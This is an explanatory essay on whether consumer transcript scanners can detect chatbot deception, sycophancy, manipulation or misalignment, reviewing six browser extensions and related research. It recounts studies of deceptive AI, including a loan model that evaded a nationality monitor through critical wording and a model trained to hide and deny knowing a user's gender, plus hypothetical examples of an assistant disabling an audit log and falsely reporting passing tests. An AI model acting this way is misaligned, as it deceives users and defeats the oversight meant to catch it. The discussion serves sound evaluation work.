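# Do consumer tools that scan chatbot conversations for deception or misalignment work?

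## What the tools claim to detect, and what validation means

Transcript scanners are tools that read the text of a chatbot conversation and return a score, a label or a warning about the chatbot's behaviour. Developers offer them as browser extensions and websites, and advertise that they detect manipulation, deception, sycophancy, "drift" and sometimes misalignment. People have some reason to want such a tool. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, one of its chatbot models, after acknowledging that the model had become sycophantic, as Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) recount in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*

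Suppose a woman pastes a long chatbot conversation about whether to leave her job into a scanner, and it returns "Manipulation risk: 72/100". She would have good reason to trust that score only if "manipulation" had a settled meaning, the scanner gave roughly the same score when she pasted in the same chat the next day, and high scores went mostly to chats that contain manipulation. Seeing the score would also have to leave her better off, which the other three conditions don't guarantee.

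### What the labels mean

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers or users did not intend and would reject. For example, a coding assistant might write, "I turned off the audit log so the job could finish," when nobody had asked for the log to be turned off and the user would have refused.

Deception is causing someone to hold a belief that the system itself represents as false. For example, an assistant would be deceiving a user if it said "I ran all the tests and they passed" despite having a record of running none. If it had mistaken an old test report for a new one, the same sentence would be an honest error. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, focus on the narrower category of strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause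 a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. This excludes models that are merely wrong and models that state known falsehoods without deceptive intent.

Manipulation is influencing someone by exploiting a weakness or bypassing their judgement, whether or not anything false is said. For example, a chatbot could manipulate a user by saying "You told me how much you hate being alone, and I'm the one who is always here", even if every word is true. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, found no consensus definition, even for manipulation between humans. They sorted existing definitions along four axes: whether training rewards the system for influencing people, whether the system acts with intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. Covertness is one way to tell manipulation from persuasion, since people usually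 know when someone is trying to persuade them. But it is hard to judge from a transcript, because it depends on what the user understood at the time.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising the user more than the facts warrant. For example, a chatbot might say "Honestly, this is one of the best business plans I've seen" about a plan with no source of income. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy and found that the word covered quite different behaviours. These can concern the user's positions or the user as a person, and can be explicit or work through tone, framing or omission. Forty-four of the papers studied models openly giving in on checkable claims, while only one studied implicit deference to the user's abilities. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, a benchmark that measures how readily a model gives in to factual rebuttals, but the least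 sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which looks at validation and framing in personal advice. These rankings could both be correct, because the benchmarks measure different behaviours.

Drift is a change in a chatbot's behaviour during a conversation, so identifying it requires comparing a line with an earlier one. "You don't need a doctor, we've worked this out together" is drift if the same chatbot urged a doctor's visit forty messages before. Researchers often mean something narrower, persona drift, which *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes as a model's gradual movement away from the personality its provider specified. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured this in Qwen 3 32B, an openly available model, by tracking its internal activations, the numbers that the network computes as it produces text. GPT-5 played the user in 100 conversations per topic. Qwen stayed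 close to its normal assistant persona in coding and writing chats but moved well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical ones. The Chrome Web Store listing for *DriftGuard*, a browser extension, uses "drift" to mean repetition, distance from the original question and falling confidence. A chat that moved from tax returns to dinner could plausibly score high on that measure even if the chatbot did nothing wrong.

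The definitions depend on facts outside the sentence, so one sentence can carry several labels or none. Suppose a chatbot writes, "You're right, you don't need to show this contract to a lawyer." If the contract is a routine gym membership, no label applies. If the chatbot gave in only because the user sounded annoyed, the line is sycophantic. If the system represents a clause in the contract as dangerous and leaves the user believing otherwise, the line is deceptive. If it also exploits the user's fear of legal fees to get past their better judgement, it is manipulative too. If the chatbot recommended a lawyer an hour earlier, the line may also be drift.

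### Claims about text, harm and the model

A scanner's output can be a claim about the text of a conversation, the conversation's effect, or the model that took part in it. The makers of these tools don't always distinguish between the three.

The text claim, which is the most modest, is that a passage has a certain feature, such as praise, urgency or a reversal of position. A careful reader with a clear definition can check it. Even so, a small change in wording can mean that the reader needs more evidence. To check "contains unwarranted praise" rather than "contains praise", the reader needs the business plan as well as the chat.

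Judging whether a conversation is harmful also requires knowing something about the person. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it. A transcript doesn't show how she fared after the conversation or how she would have fared without it. The wording of a chat is also an imperfect guide to its effects. Ye and colleagues describe an experiment by Rathje and colleagues (2025) in which validating language mainly made people enjoy the chatbot more, while one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme. A scanner that looks for validating language might therefore give a worse score to a chat that the user simply enjoyed than to one that made the user's attitudes more extreme.

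The claim that a model is misaligned is the broadest, because it covers how the model would behave in conversations nobody has pasted in. If a user asks a chatbot to play a con man, the transcript will contain many lies but little evidence of the model's aims. Smith and colleagues discuss a harder case, in which researchers trained a model to assess loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to summarise disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. This could be planned concealment or a habit learned in training, and the summaries alone aren't enough to tell which. Smith and colleagues argue that labelling such behaviour strategic deception requires claims about the model's beliefs and goals, and evidence of what it would do in other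 scenarios. To get that evidence, an investigator would have to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour changed.

The tools' advertised claims cover all of these levels. The Chrome Web Store listing for *Yar* describes a scale based on 23 language features, with the top verdict "Almost certainly telling you what you want to hear". The listing for *RogueAI* offers both flags for manipulative language and a score for "ethical/safety alignment", and the listing for *AI Inspector* includes developers "detecting alignment failures" among its users. Evidence that a tool detects flattering phrases supports the claim about text but does not settle the other two.

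### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Suppose someone has settled on one definition and established, independently of the scanner, which of 200 conversations are bad. Those answers are the ground truth. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* explains that medical researchers once called this the "gold standard" but increasingly prefer "reference standard", because the standard itself may be faulty. The figures below are invented.

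| | Truly bad | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 24 | 54 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 136 | 146 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly bad conversations that the tool flags, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Specificity is the share of truly harmless conversations that it leaves unflagged, here 136 of 160, or 85%. Both use the table's columns, which group conversations by whether they are truly bad. The woman with the score of 72 has only the tool's verdict and wants to know whether it is right, so she needs the top row, which shows the flagged conversations. Of those 54 conversations, 30 are bad, so the positive predictive value, the share of flagged conversations that are truly bad, is about 56%. That share depends on the base rate, which is how common the bad behaviour is among the scanned conversations (here 20%). *Foundational Statistical Principles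 in Medical Research* makes the same point about tests for disease.

The scanner is right on 166 of the 200 conversations, or 83%, but a program that flagged nothing would be right on 160, or 80%. Accuracy alone is therefore nearly uninformative when most conversations are harmless.

Most scanners that give a number out of 100 need a cut-off before they can flag anything, and moving it reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. With a stricter cut-off, the same tool might catch only 20 of the 40 bad conversations and wrongly flag only 8 harmless ones, so sensitivity falls to 50% and specificity rises to 95%. To compare tools without fixing a cut-off, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible cut-off. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*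 explains the AUROC more simply as the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Forty bad and 160 harmless conversations make 6,400 such pairs. If the bad one scores higher in 5,440 of them, and there are no ties, the AUROC is 0.85. Random scoring would give about 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. The AUROC measures only how well a tool ranks conversations, so it does not show that a score of 72 means a 72% chance of manipulation, or where the cut-off should go.

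Often there is no ground truth, only another reader's opinion. Suppose the columns of the table record one human rater's labels. The scanner and the rater agree on 83% of the conversations, but they would agree on many by luck, since both call most chats harmless. Kappa corrects for this. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* gives its general form:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ the share expected by chance. In Cohen's version, which *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* sets out, pₑ is calculated from each rater's own totals. The scanner flags 27% of conversations and the human 20%, so by chance both would flag 0.27 × 0.20 = 0.054 of them and both would pass 0.73 × 0.80 = 0.584. That makes pₑ 0.638 and kappa (0.83 − 0.638) / (1 − 0.638), or about 0.53. The program that flags nothing gets a kappa of 0. If chance instead meant two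 people tossing fair coins, pₑ would be 0.5 and the same table would give a kappa of 0.66, so a published kappa means little unless readers know which version was used.

### Four ways to test a scanner

A scanner is reliable if it gives the same input the same score every time. One that counts phrases by a fixed rule always does. One built on an LLM judge, a language model instructed to label or score another model's output, may not. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts, then ran the identical comparison again with the randomness setting at zero. The outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts, but the overall score moved by only about one point because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Outcomes changed for 43.4% of near-ties, compared with about 5% of cases where the judge's preference had been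 strong. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated each of 29 comparisons fifty times with two small OpenAI models and found that, on average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority. He deliberately chose closely matched answers, so the experiment was something of a stress test. Neither experiment scored whole chats for manipulation, but Yorke's results show that a judge's average can be stable across many cases while its individual verdicts are not, and someone scanning one conversation relies on a single verdict.

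Perfect repeatability would not show that a tool is accurate either. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small models by having each score 300 short answers three times. One of them, LLaMA-3-8B, gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores correlated at only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. It also scored the answers about 23 points too high out of 100. The study is small and the models are old, but the gap between consistency and accuracy is large.

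Agreement with raters is a separate test, and it can be no better than the raters. Tiwari's nine raters agreed with one another almost perfectly. Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts to rate how sycophantic 24 behaviours were, and the reliability was 0.184 for a single expert's ratings and 0.960 for the average of the whole panel, where 1 is perfect. A scanner checked against one or two readers is therefore checked against very noisy ratings. Most checking still stops at agreement. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) reports that researchers who use language models as measuring instruments validate them inconsistently and rely heavily on convergent validity, which means showing that one measure correlates with another measure of the same thing.

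Showing that a scanner is accurate takes more than agreement with human raters, since both can make the same mistake. It requires conversations whose correct labels are known, which researchers can create by instructing a chatbot how to behave. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) did this for *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, an eight-item questionnaire they developed with 877 participants. They used conversations in which a chatbot had been told either to flatter the user or to challenge them, and treated those instructions as the ground truth. The chatbots told to flatter scored higher, as expected. This supports the scale, though such extreme examples are probably easier to tell apart than the conversations people would paste into a scanner. Creating labeled examples of strategic deception is much harder. A model told to deceive may only be role-playing, and Smith and colleagues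 argue that researchers still lack examples they can label with confidence.

Usefulness depends on how the score affects the user. The woman deciding about her job may learn nothing from a correct 72 if she can't tell which of the sixty messages produced it, and a low score could lead her to trust a conversation she should doubt. A rough score might still help if it prompted her to ask a friend. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to see the score or not, then compare what the two groups later believed and did.

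## What the tools do and what their makers publish

Six transcript scanners have store pages detailed enough to compare: *RogueAI*, *DSAIN Reliability Lens*, *YourAIGuard*, *AI Inspector*, *AI Trust Analysis* and *Blackbird Scope*. YourAIGuard is an add-on for Firefox and the others are for Chrome. None of the six pages gives sensitivity, specificity or any other error rate measured on labelled conversations. The tools may still be accurate, but users have to judge them by how they work and by the research their makers cite.

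Few people seem to use them. The Chrome Web Store showed three users each for AI Inspector and Blackbird Scope, and 13 for AI Trust Analysis. Two sites that catalogue extensions list slightly more, with five for Blackbird Scope on Extension Auditor and 15 for AI Trust Analysis on Chromeboard. The pages for the other three tools show no user count, though YourAIGuard and DSAIN Reliability Lens each have a single five-star rating.

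| Tool | Version and date | Users shown | Basis of the score | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RogueAI | 1.0.2, 8 January 2026 | None given | Phrases and rules | Scores of 0–18 and 0–100, highlighted phrases |
| DSAIN Reliability Lens | 1.0.0, 6 April 2026 | None given | Language patterns | Grade from A to F, nine sub-scores |
| YourAIGuard | 2.1.0, 9 March 2026 | None given | Sentence embeddings | Five pass/fail checks, a coloured light after 20 exchanges |
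| AI Inspector | 1.1.0, 25 November 2025 | 3 | Answers from a chatbot the user chooses | Three indices, more than 20 other metrics |
| AI Trust Analysis | 1.0.0, 20 May 2025 | 13–15 | AI ratings, weighted by a user survey | Trust score |
| Blackbird Scope | 1.2.0, 25 April 2026 | 3–5 | Not explained | Three grades beside each reply |

### Phrase lists and rules

RogueAI users select a passage or scan a whole web page. The extension highlights risky phrases and returns two scores. The first, SCAB, runs from 0 to 18 and covers six domains named EGO, VIBE, EVIL, TIME, REBEL and TRUST. The second, PRIS, runs from 0 to 100 and covers signs such as suggestion pressure, urgency, paranoia and sleep disturbance. On the Chrome Web Store page, the maker doesn't define the six domains or say whether a high SCAB score is good or bad.

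The maker describes the scoring as "heuristics" that run entirely offline. The whole extension is less than 19 kilobytes, far too small to hold a language model, so it almost certainly works from a list of phrases and some rules for adding them up.

This kind of program can respond only to the phrases on its list. Suppose it gives 2 points for "absolutely right", 2 for "brilliant" and 3 for "trust me". One chatbot writes, "You're absolutely right, it's a brilliant plan. Trust me, you don't need an accountant." That reply scores 7. Another writes, "The personal allowance for income tax in England is £15,570." The real figure is £12,570, but the reply scores 0. Both replies could cost the user money. Adding a thousand more phrases to the list wouldn't change the second score, because the reply's wording is ordinary. The program would also give 3 points to "Be wary of any adviser who says 'trust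 me'", which is good advice.

Human coders can judge the same phrases better because they read what comes next. *Kit 2 · System → User*, a written guide to labelling chatbot replies, lists "You're absolutely right" as an example of baseless agreement, but the label applies only if the chatbot adds no analysis of its own. A phrase list can find those words much more easily than it can detect whether the rest of the reply contains any analysis.

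RogueAI's second score may also reflect the user's behaviour rather than the chatbot's. A user is more likely than a chatbot to reveal paranoia, sleep disturbance or confusion about reality, and the option to scan a whole page would presumably include the user's messages as well as the replies. If a user wrote "I haven't slept in three days" and the chatbot sensibly told them to see a doctor, the conversation might therefore get a high score. That could be a useful warning about the user's health, but it would be unfair to the chatbot. RogueAI's maker describes the tool as an aid rather than a substitute for judgement, and tells users to verify sensitive information independently and seek professional help in emergencies.

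DSAIN Reliability Lens grades every reply from A to F, and tapping the grade shows nine dimensions. It looks for flattery, factual claims without citations, precise statistics without a source, and a gap between how confident the chatbot sounds and how much evidence it provides. Its maker says that it is "not a fact-checker" and that the current version relies on linguistic patterns, but plans to add checks against outside databases later.

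The maker offers "34.7% growth rate" as an example of an invented statistic, but a program that looks only at the text can't detect whether a figure was invented, only that it has no source attached. If the tool rewards citations, a chatbot could improve its grade by making one up, and a correct answer without citations could get a low grade. The maker also describes the tool as grounded in peer-reviewed research but doesn't name a paper, so readers can't find out what that research tested.

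Makers of similar tools differ in how much they promise. *Yesbot*, which had one user, offers a sycophancy score and an explanation, and its maker states that it doesn't judge whether a reply is correct. The maker of *sidemind.ai* says it detects hallucinations (false or invented statements) using metrics computed entirely in the browser. It might notice a reply that contradicts itself, but it's hard to see how it could tell whether £15,570 or £12,570 is the correct figure without looking anything up.

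Yar was at version 1.0.0 on 2 March 2026, according to Chromeboard. When a reply scores high, Yar explains why in plain language and suggests prompts the user can paste in to push back, according to its Chrome Web Store page. I find no reason to think these features make the score more accurate, but a prompt asking the chatbot for the case against a plan could help the user even if the score was wrong.

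### Sentence embeddings and the "instability" score

YourAIGuard checks every ChatGPT reply automatically. It contains MiniLM, a small language model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a tool can match "see a doctor" with "get medical advice" even though the phrases share no words.

The extension gives each reply a pass or fail on five dimensions:

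- whether the reply flags risks
- whether it grounds its reasoning in evidence
- whether it holds a reasoned position instead of telling users what they want to hear
- whether it considers other people who might be affected
- whether it recommends an expert when one is needed

The *YourAIGuard* page doesn't explain how the tool turns embeddings into passes and fails. One common method is to compare a reply with example sentences, so a reply close enough to "you should check this with a professional" would pass the last test. If YourAIGuard works this way, it can detect that a reply mentions a lawyer, but it would have trouble determining whether the user's gym contract needed one.

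After 20 exchanges, the user also sees a green, yellow or red light for the whole conversation. Red means the AI's reasoning "may be unreliable". The developer advertises a "research proven methodology" and names a paper on temporal instability. A preprint (a paper posted without peer review) with almost the same title, *Temporal Instability Phases Precede Reasoning Failure in Generative Models*, uses the same five criteria. That version of the preprint is dated 9 March 2026, the day of the extension's last update.

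The preprint's method starts by counting how many of the five criteria each reply fails. It then compares the last 5 replies with the last 20:

S = Δ + B + M

Δ is the average number of failures per reply over the last 5 replies, minus the average over the last 20. B is the length of the longest run of consecutive replies that each had at least one failure, divided by 5. M is the largest drop in any single criterion's pass rate from the last 20 replies to the last 5.

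Suppose a chatbot passes every criterion for 15 replies, then gives five more, including three flattering ones in a row that each fail the third criterion. The recent average is 3/5, or 0.6, and the longer average is 3/20, or 0.15, so Δ is 0.45. B is 3/5, or 0.6. The pass rate on the third criterion falls from 85% to 40%, so M is 0.45. The total is 1.5.

Suppose another chatbot flatters the user in all 20 replies. Nothing changes between the two windows, so Δ and M are both 0. If the run is counted within the last five replies, as a later version of the preprint specifies, B is 1 and the total is also 1. The chatbot that failed 20 times therefore gets a lower instability score than the one that failed three times. This is reasonable for a measure of change, but someone looking at a coloured light might well think it shows how bad the conversation is.

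The first of the preprint's two main findings is that instability persists, meaning that high scores tend to follow high scores. With windows of 10 and 20 replies, the correlation between consecutive scores was 0.847. But consecutive scores share most of their data, since each window of 20 replies has 19 in common with the next. Even if failures were completely random, consecutive values of Δ alone would have a correlation of 0.85. The preprint compares the real scores with shuffled ones, but shuffling the scores removes the overlap, so almost any moving average would pass this test. The finding is therefore very weak evidence that chatbots go through lasting bad phases.

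The second finding is more relevant to the extension. The author compared the quarter of replies with the highest instability scores to the quarter with the lowest, checking how often a failure followed within the next five replies. Failures were 11% to 58% more likely after high scores, depending on which of 11 pairs of windows was used. The windows of 5 and 20 used to define the score gave 43%.

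There are several reasons to be cautious about applying these figures to YourAIGuard:

- The results with a 20-reply window came from only 22 of the 237 conversations, because the rest were too short.
- The comparison left out the middle half of the scores, which is where many users' scores would fall.
- The author doesn't explain who decided which replies were failures, or how each reply got its five marks, and doesn't mention MiniLM.
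- High scores did not predict hallucinations.

The last point is a problem for an extension whose page opens with a warning that AI models can sound confident when they're wrong. On this evidence, the user can learn little from a green light about whether the facts are right.

The current version of the preprint, *Temporal Instability Phases Precede and Predict Reasoning Error in Generative Pre-Trained Transformers*, describes a more careful study. The study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 conversations from a public collection, with failures labeled by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Human reviewers checked ten samples of 25 replies and judged 96% of the labels correct. The instability score predicted failure within the next three replies with an AUROC of 0.806, well above chance. It also predicted failure in new data, though the effect was usually smaller. Failure within five replies was 65% more likely in the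 high-risk state than in the low-risk state in the main test set, and 55% and 25% more likely in two held-out sets.

But the author had changed the method by then. The newer program has seven criteria instead of five, relies mainly on counts of words and word pairs, and uses windows of 3 and 10 replies. YourAIGuard's page still describes five criteria, embeddings and a wait of 20 exchanges, so the 0.806 is a different program's result. The study also counted a reply as a failure if it was seriously incomplete or didn't answer the question, and had no category for sycophancy or deception. The author left factual accuracy out of the seven criteria because a program can't assess it without outside knowledge. The two preprints give some reason to investigate whether trouble in a conversation can be predicted, but someone would have to run YourAIGuard on labelled conversations to find out whether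 it does so.

### Scores that come from another chatbot

AI Inspector relies on a chatbot for most of the judging. The user copies prompts from the extension into ChatGPT, Claude or another system, then pastes the answers back, and the extension turns them into scores. A quick assessment takes 3 to 10 minutes and a full one takes 30 to 60. Because the user chooses which LLM acts as the judge, it could be the chatbot they are worried about. Yorke's repeated comparisons suggest that the same user might also get a different result the next day.

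The resulting indices measure less than their names imply. In Gyro Governance's *AI-Empowered Governance Apps*, the tool's code repository, the "Alignment Rate" is the number of quality points per minute. An answer with a quality score of 80 would get a rate of 8 if it took ten minutes and 16 if it took five. A model could pursue an aim its user would reject and still produce polished work quickly, so the rate has little to do with alignment as researchers use the word. The repository defines the "Superintelligence Index" as a measure of behavioural balance with an optimum of 100, while the Chrome Web Store page describes it as a measure of reasoning depth.

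The maker also advertises the tool as a way to mitigate deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training or testing so that it can pursue different aims later. As with strategic deception, a pasted answer alone isn't enough to detect it. The Chrome Web Store page for the previous version, released on 27 October 2025, advertised an "AI Lie Detector" with a deception risk score from 0 to 100, based on imbalances between scores on 12 criteria. The idea seems to be that a reply is suspicious if it scores high on style and low on substance. Such a reply might sometimes be deceptive, but a hurried honest answer can also score unevenly, and a competent lie might score well on every criterion. By the 25 November version, the maker had dropped the lie detector from the store page.

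On the October page, the maker offered mathematics as evidence, describing the metrics as "derived from mathematical principles rather than empirical observations" and naming a technique called Hodge decomposition. According to the repository, the calculation uses a network of four points, each connected to the other three, which makes six links. If each link carries a number, the technique splits the six numbers into a part that differences between the four points can explain and a part that circulates in loops. This is real mathematics and can show whether a set of scores is internally consistent. However, if the chatbot acting as judge scores a dishonest answer 9 out of 10, the calculation uses that 9, and only a comparison with known cases, which is an empirical observation, could show that the score was wrong.

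The same maker's page on *Gyroscope Alignment Diagnostics* describes runs of six reasoning cycles and a method for spotting sycophancy, hallucination and goal drift. The stated purpose is to test whether structured prompting improves a model's behaviour. Such an experiment uses the scores to measure improvement, so it can't also show that the scores are accurate.

AI Trust Analysis combines what its developer calls "AI-powered evaluations" with weights calculated from a survey of users. Users can import conversations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, or type them in. Unlike most of the other tools, it adapts a method that academics have published and tested, the FRIES score from *Benchmarking Trust* by Rutinowski, Klüttermann and colleagues. FRIES stands for fairness, robustness, integrity, explainability and safety.

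In the original method, a person picks one to three risks for each of these five aspects. They rate each risk from 0 to 10 on how likely it is, how serious it would be and how easy it would be to detect, with higher numbers meaning less cause for concern. The score for a risk is the cube root of the three ratings multiplied together. For example, ratings of 4, 4 and 8 give the cube root of 128, or 5.04. The method averages the risk scores within each aspect, then takes a weighted average of the aspects to get a final score out of 10.

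The way the formula treats a zero can change the total a lot. If four of five equally weighted aspects score 8 and the fifth scores 0, the algorithm printed in the paper gives a total of 6.4. But according to the Lamarr Institute, a research institute involved in the work, a zero of this kind should make the total 0. The developer of AI Trust Analysis doesn't say on the store page which rule the extension follows.

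To test the method, Rutinowski and colleagues asked ten machine learning researchers and users to score three datasets and three models, and checked whether the participants' scores agreed. They mostly did, with some large exceptions. DukeMTMC, a dataset retracted because it contained recordings of people made without their knowledge, averaged 3.12, but two participants gave it a 5. GPT-3, the only language model in the test, averaged 3.19. Participants complained that the middle of the scale was ambiguous, and Rutinowski and colleagues described the experiment as small-scale.

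Very little of this carries over to the extension. The participants rated whole models and datasets, using risks such as "changes made to the model cannot be tracked", and a single reply can't show whether anyone has tampered with the model that wrote it. Safety in the FRIES score means protecting models and confidential data from unauthorised access. Under that definition, a chatbot could urge someone to stop taking their medication without losing any points, although the extension may use a different one. The developer also replaced the human raters with an AI, so the evidence that people agree with one another doesn't apply either. The user survey might show which qualities people care about most, but it can't show which replies have them.

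### Real-time grading

Blackbird Scope shows grades for faithfulness, precision and reliability next to each reply from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Mistral's Le Chat. It flags sycophancy, overconfidence, ungrounded claims, missing context and incomplete answers. A second free tier looks for patterns across a whole conversation, up to ten times a day. A paid third tier is for professionals who need "defensible, auditable AI use".

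The company behind it, EverythingThreads, doesn't explain on that page how it calculates the grades or what a reply is supposed to be faithful to. In research on language models, faithfulness often means that a summary sticks to the document it summarises, but most people who ask a chatbot for advice haven't given it a document. A professional would need to know what the grade meant before citing it to defend a decision.

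The company has since renamed the extension LiveScope, and its newer pages give more detail. The Firefox version looks for flattering openings, hidden hedges, unsupported claims and over-confident assertions. It highlights the patterns that determined the score and plots a trend over the last 50 replies. A phrase list could do much of this, but another copy of the Firefox page shows that the extension asks for access to a remote server and to Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, so it may also use a model. The company promises that its server doesn't keep the text after handling a request.

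LiveScope's most concrete feature is a number check. According to its Chrome Web Store page, it picks out the figures in a reply and compares some common British ones, such as money amounts, with GOV.UK, the government's website. If the personal allowance is among them, this check would catch the £15,570 that scored 0 on the phrase list. It covers a narrow set of facts and doesn't detect manipulation, but users can confirm the result by opening the government page. The free Source Finder similarly lists the sources a reply cites so that users can look them up.

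Outsiders could test several of these tools without the makers' help. RogueAI works offline, and its store page names the file that contains the scoring rules. AI Inspector's code is public under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify it. A tester would also have to record which chatbot acted as judge. If a tool scores text on a remote server, the company can change the method at any time, so an error rate measured one month might not apply the next.

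## What the text of a conversation can and cannot reveal

Deception depends on what a system represents as true, but a scanner has only the text of the conversation. An assistant that is lying and one that has misread an old report can both write "I ran all the tests and they passed", and a scanner has no basis for scoring them differently. A longer phrase list or a better language model wouldn't change this.

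This argument shows that text can't settle every case, but it doesn't show that text is useless. If chatbots tended to word their lies differently from their honest replies, a scanner could detect the difference and do better than chance. Smith and colleagues compare this with interrogating people, which works, to the extent it does, because liars are often more stressed. Researchers have to test whether chatbots' lies differ in this way, and the results so far vary a lot with the kind of lie.

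It also matters what "represents as true" means. Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief helps predict what it will do. The evidence for a belief, by that definition, is spread over many situations, but someone using a scanner usually has only one conversation.

### What would expose a misleading reply

Sometimes the evidence is elsewhere in the same chat. For example, a chatbot might write "I can't open links" in message 5 and "I read the article you linked, and it supports your plan" in message 30. A scanner that reads the whole conversation could catch this, but one that grades each reply separately would miss it. The contradiction doesn't prove deception, or even error, since the user may have switched on web browsing in between. Smith and colleagues add that when a model only talks, it is hard to say which of two conflicting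 statements reflects its belief. Actions are better evidence of belief than words, as when a man says the ice on a pond is safe but walks around it.

Other replies, like the one that put the personal allowance at £15,570 instead of £12,570, conflict with a fact that anyone could look up. A scanner can catch these if it has the right answer or can find it, as LiveScope may for some British figures. Again, this shows that the reply is wrong but not whether the model represented it as wrong, though a user about to file a tax return may not care about the difference.

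The hardest cases depend on information that only the model or its developer has. Suppose a shop instructs its assistant to favour the shop's own brand and not to disclose this. A customer asks whether it has any such instructions, and it replies, "No, I just recommend whatever suits you best." An honest assistant with no such instructions could give the same reply, so a scanner can't detect the lie from the text. Somebody with access to the instructions would spot it immediately.

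In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a model at the UK's AI Security Institute to assume that the user was female and to deny knowing it. When asked directly, the model replied that it had no information about the user's gender, as an ordinary chatbot would. When asked in another conversation to translate a sentence about going to the bakery, it wrote "je suis allée", using the feminine form. A scanner might detect the mismatch if it had both conversations, but the denial alone would show no sign of the lie.

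A reply can also mislead by leaving something out. Suppose a woman asks whether a certain savings account would suit her emergency fund. The chatbot correctly describes the interest rate and the deposit protection but doesn't mention that withdrawals need 90 days' notice. A scanner could catch this only if it had the account's terms or knew enough about savings to ask about access. Even then, it couldn't tell whether the chatbot left the notice period out deliberately or was just being brief. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) faced a similar problem in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They at first restricted their experiments to outright fabrications because the full truth needed to label an omission or an exaggeration is often unavailable.

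### Why labelled examples are scarce

A scanner's maker could try to overcome these problems by collecting conversations known to be deceptive and checking how many the tool flags. Smith and colleagues argue, for three reasons, that no such collection yet exists for strategic deception.

Behaviour can mislead people without any plan behind it. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. If the dog keeps whining even when its owner is plainly sceptical, it is probably acting from habit. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. Its replies to Alice look like lies, but Smith and colleagues think it is probably producing a trained response without aiming to make Alice believe anything.

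Role-play can also make it hard to tell whether a model is being deceptive. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who has to brief the President after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that the documents were safe, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK would label this reply dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the situation was real. When they asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher.

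A prompt may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, Gemini almost always gave up its role when the user told it to stop role-playing. They conclude that the Qwen prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, Gemini was sincere when it falsely said it was Qwen.

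They go on to assess five workarounds:

- Researchers could look for statements the model believes to be false, and ignore intent. Such statements are easier to produce, but someone still has to establish what the model believes and decide whether fiction counts.
- They could take labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. A model that writes out a plan to mislead the user gives a clear label. However, this method labels every unwritten deception as honest, and later models may stop writing such plans down.
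- They could train a known belief into a model. They would then have to check that the belief had taken hold, which is the original problem again.
- They could study deception that arises without prompting, especially in systems that take actions as well as talk. These cases are more realistic but usually have more competing explanations.
- They could hope that detectors built on simple lies also work on strategic ones. That may turn out to be true, but nobody can confirm it without examples of strategic lies.

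Smith and colleagues consider these approaches valuable but insufficient, though they don't think the problem is insoluble. The problem is harder for the maker of a transcript scanner than for a laboratory, because a researcher can rerun a conversation with one detail changed and see what the model does, which isn't possible with only a pasted chat. A "deception" score tuned on pasted chats therefore presumably responds to wording that people find suspicious.

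### Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) uses the first of those workarounds. It collects lies and honest replies written by open models, which anyone can download and inspect. The lies vary in subject and in the model's reason for lying. The researchers generally label a reply by comparing it with the same model's answer under neutral conditions. The table describes five of the settings, and the last column lists what a person would need to recognise the lie.

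| Setting | The lie | What a reader would need |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | The model misjudges a simple factual statement after an instruction to deceive | The correct answer |
| Harm-pressure choice | It picks a wrong option when the question comes with a harmful purpose | The correct answer |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | It denies knowing how to do something hazardous | Evidence of what the model knows |
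| Convincing game | It claims the opposite of its usual description of itself | The model's usual description |
| Gender Secret | It denies knowing the user's gender | Its training, or its behaviour elsewhere |

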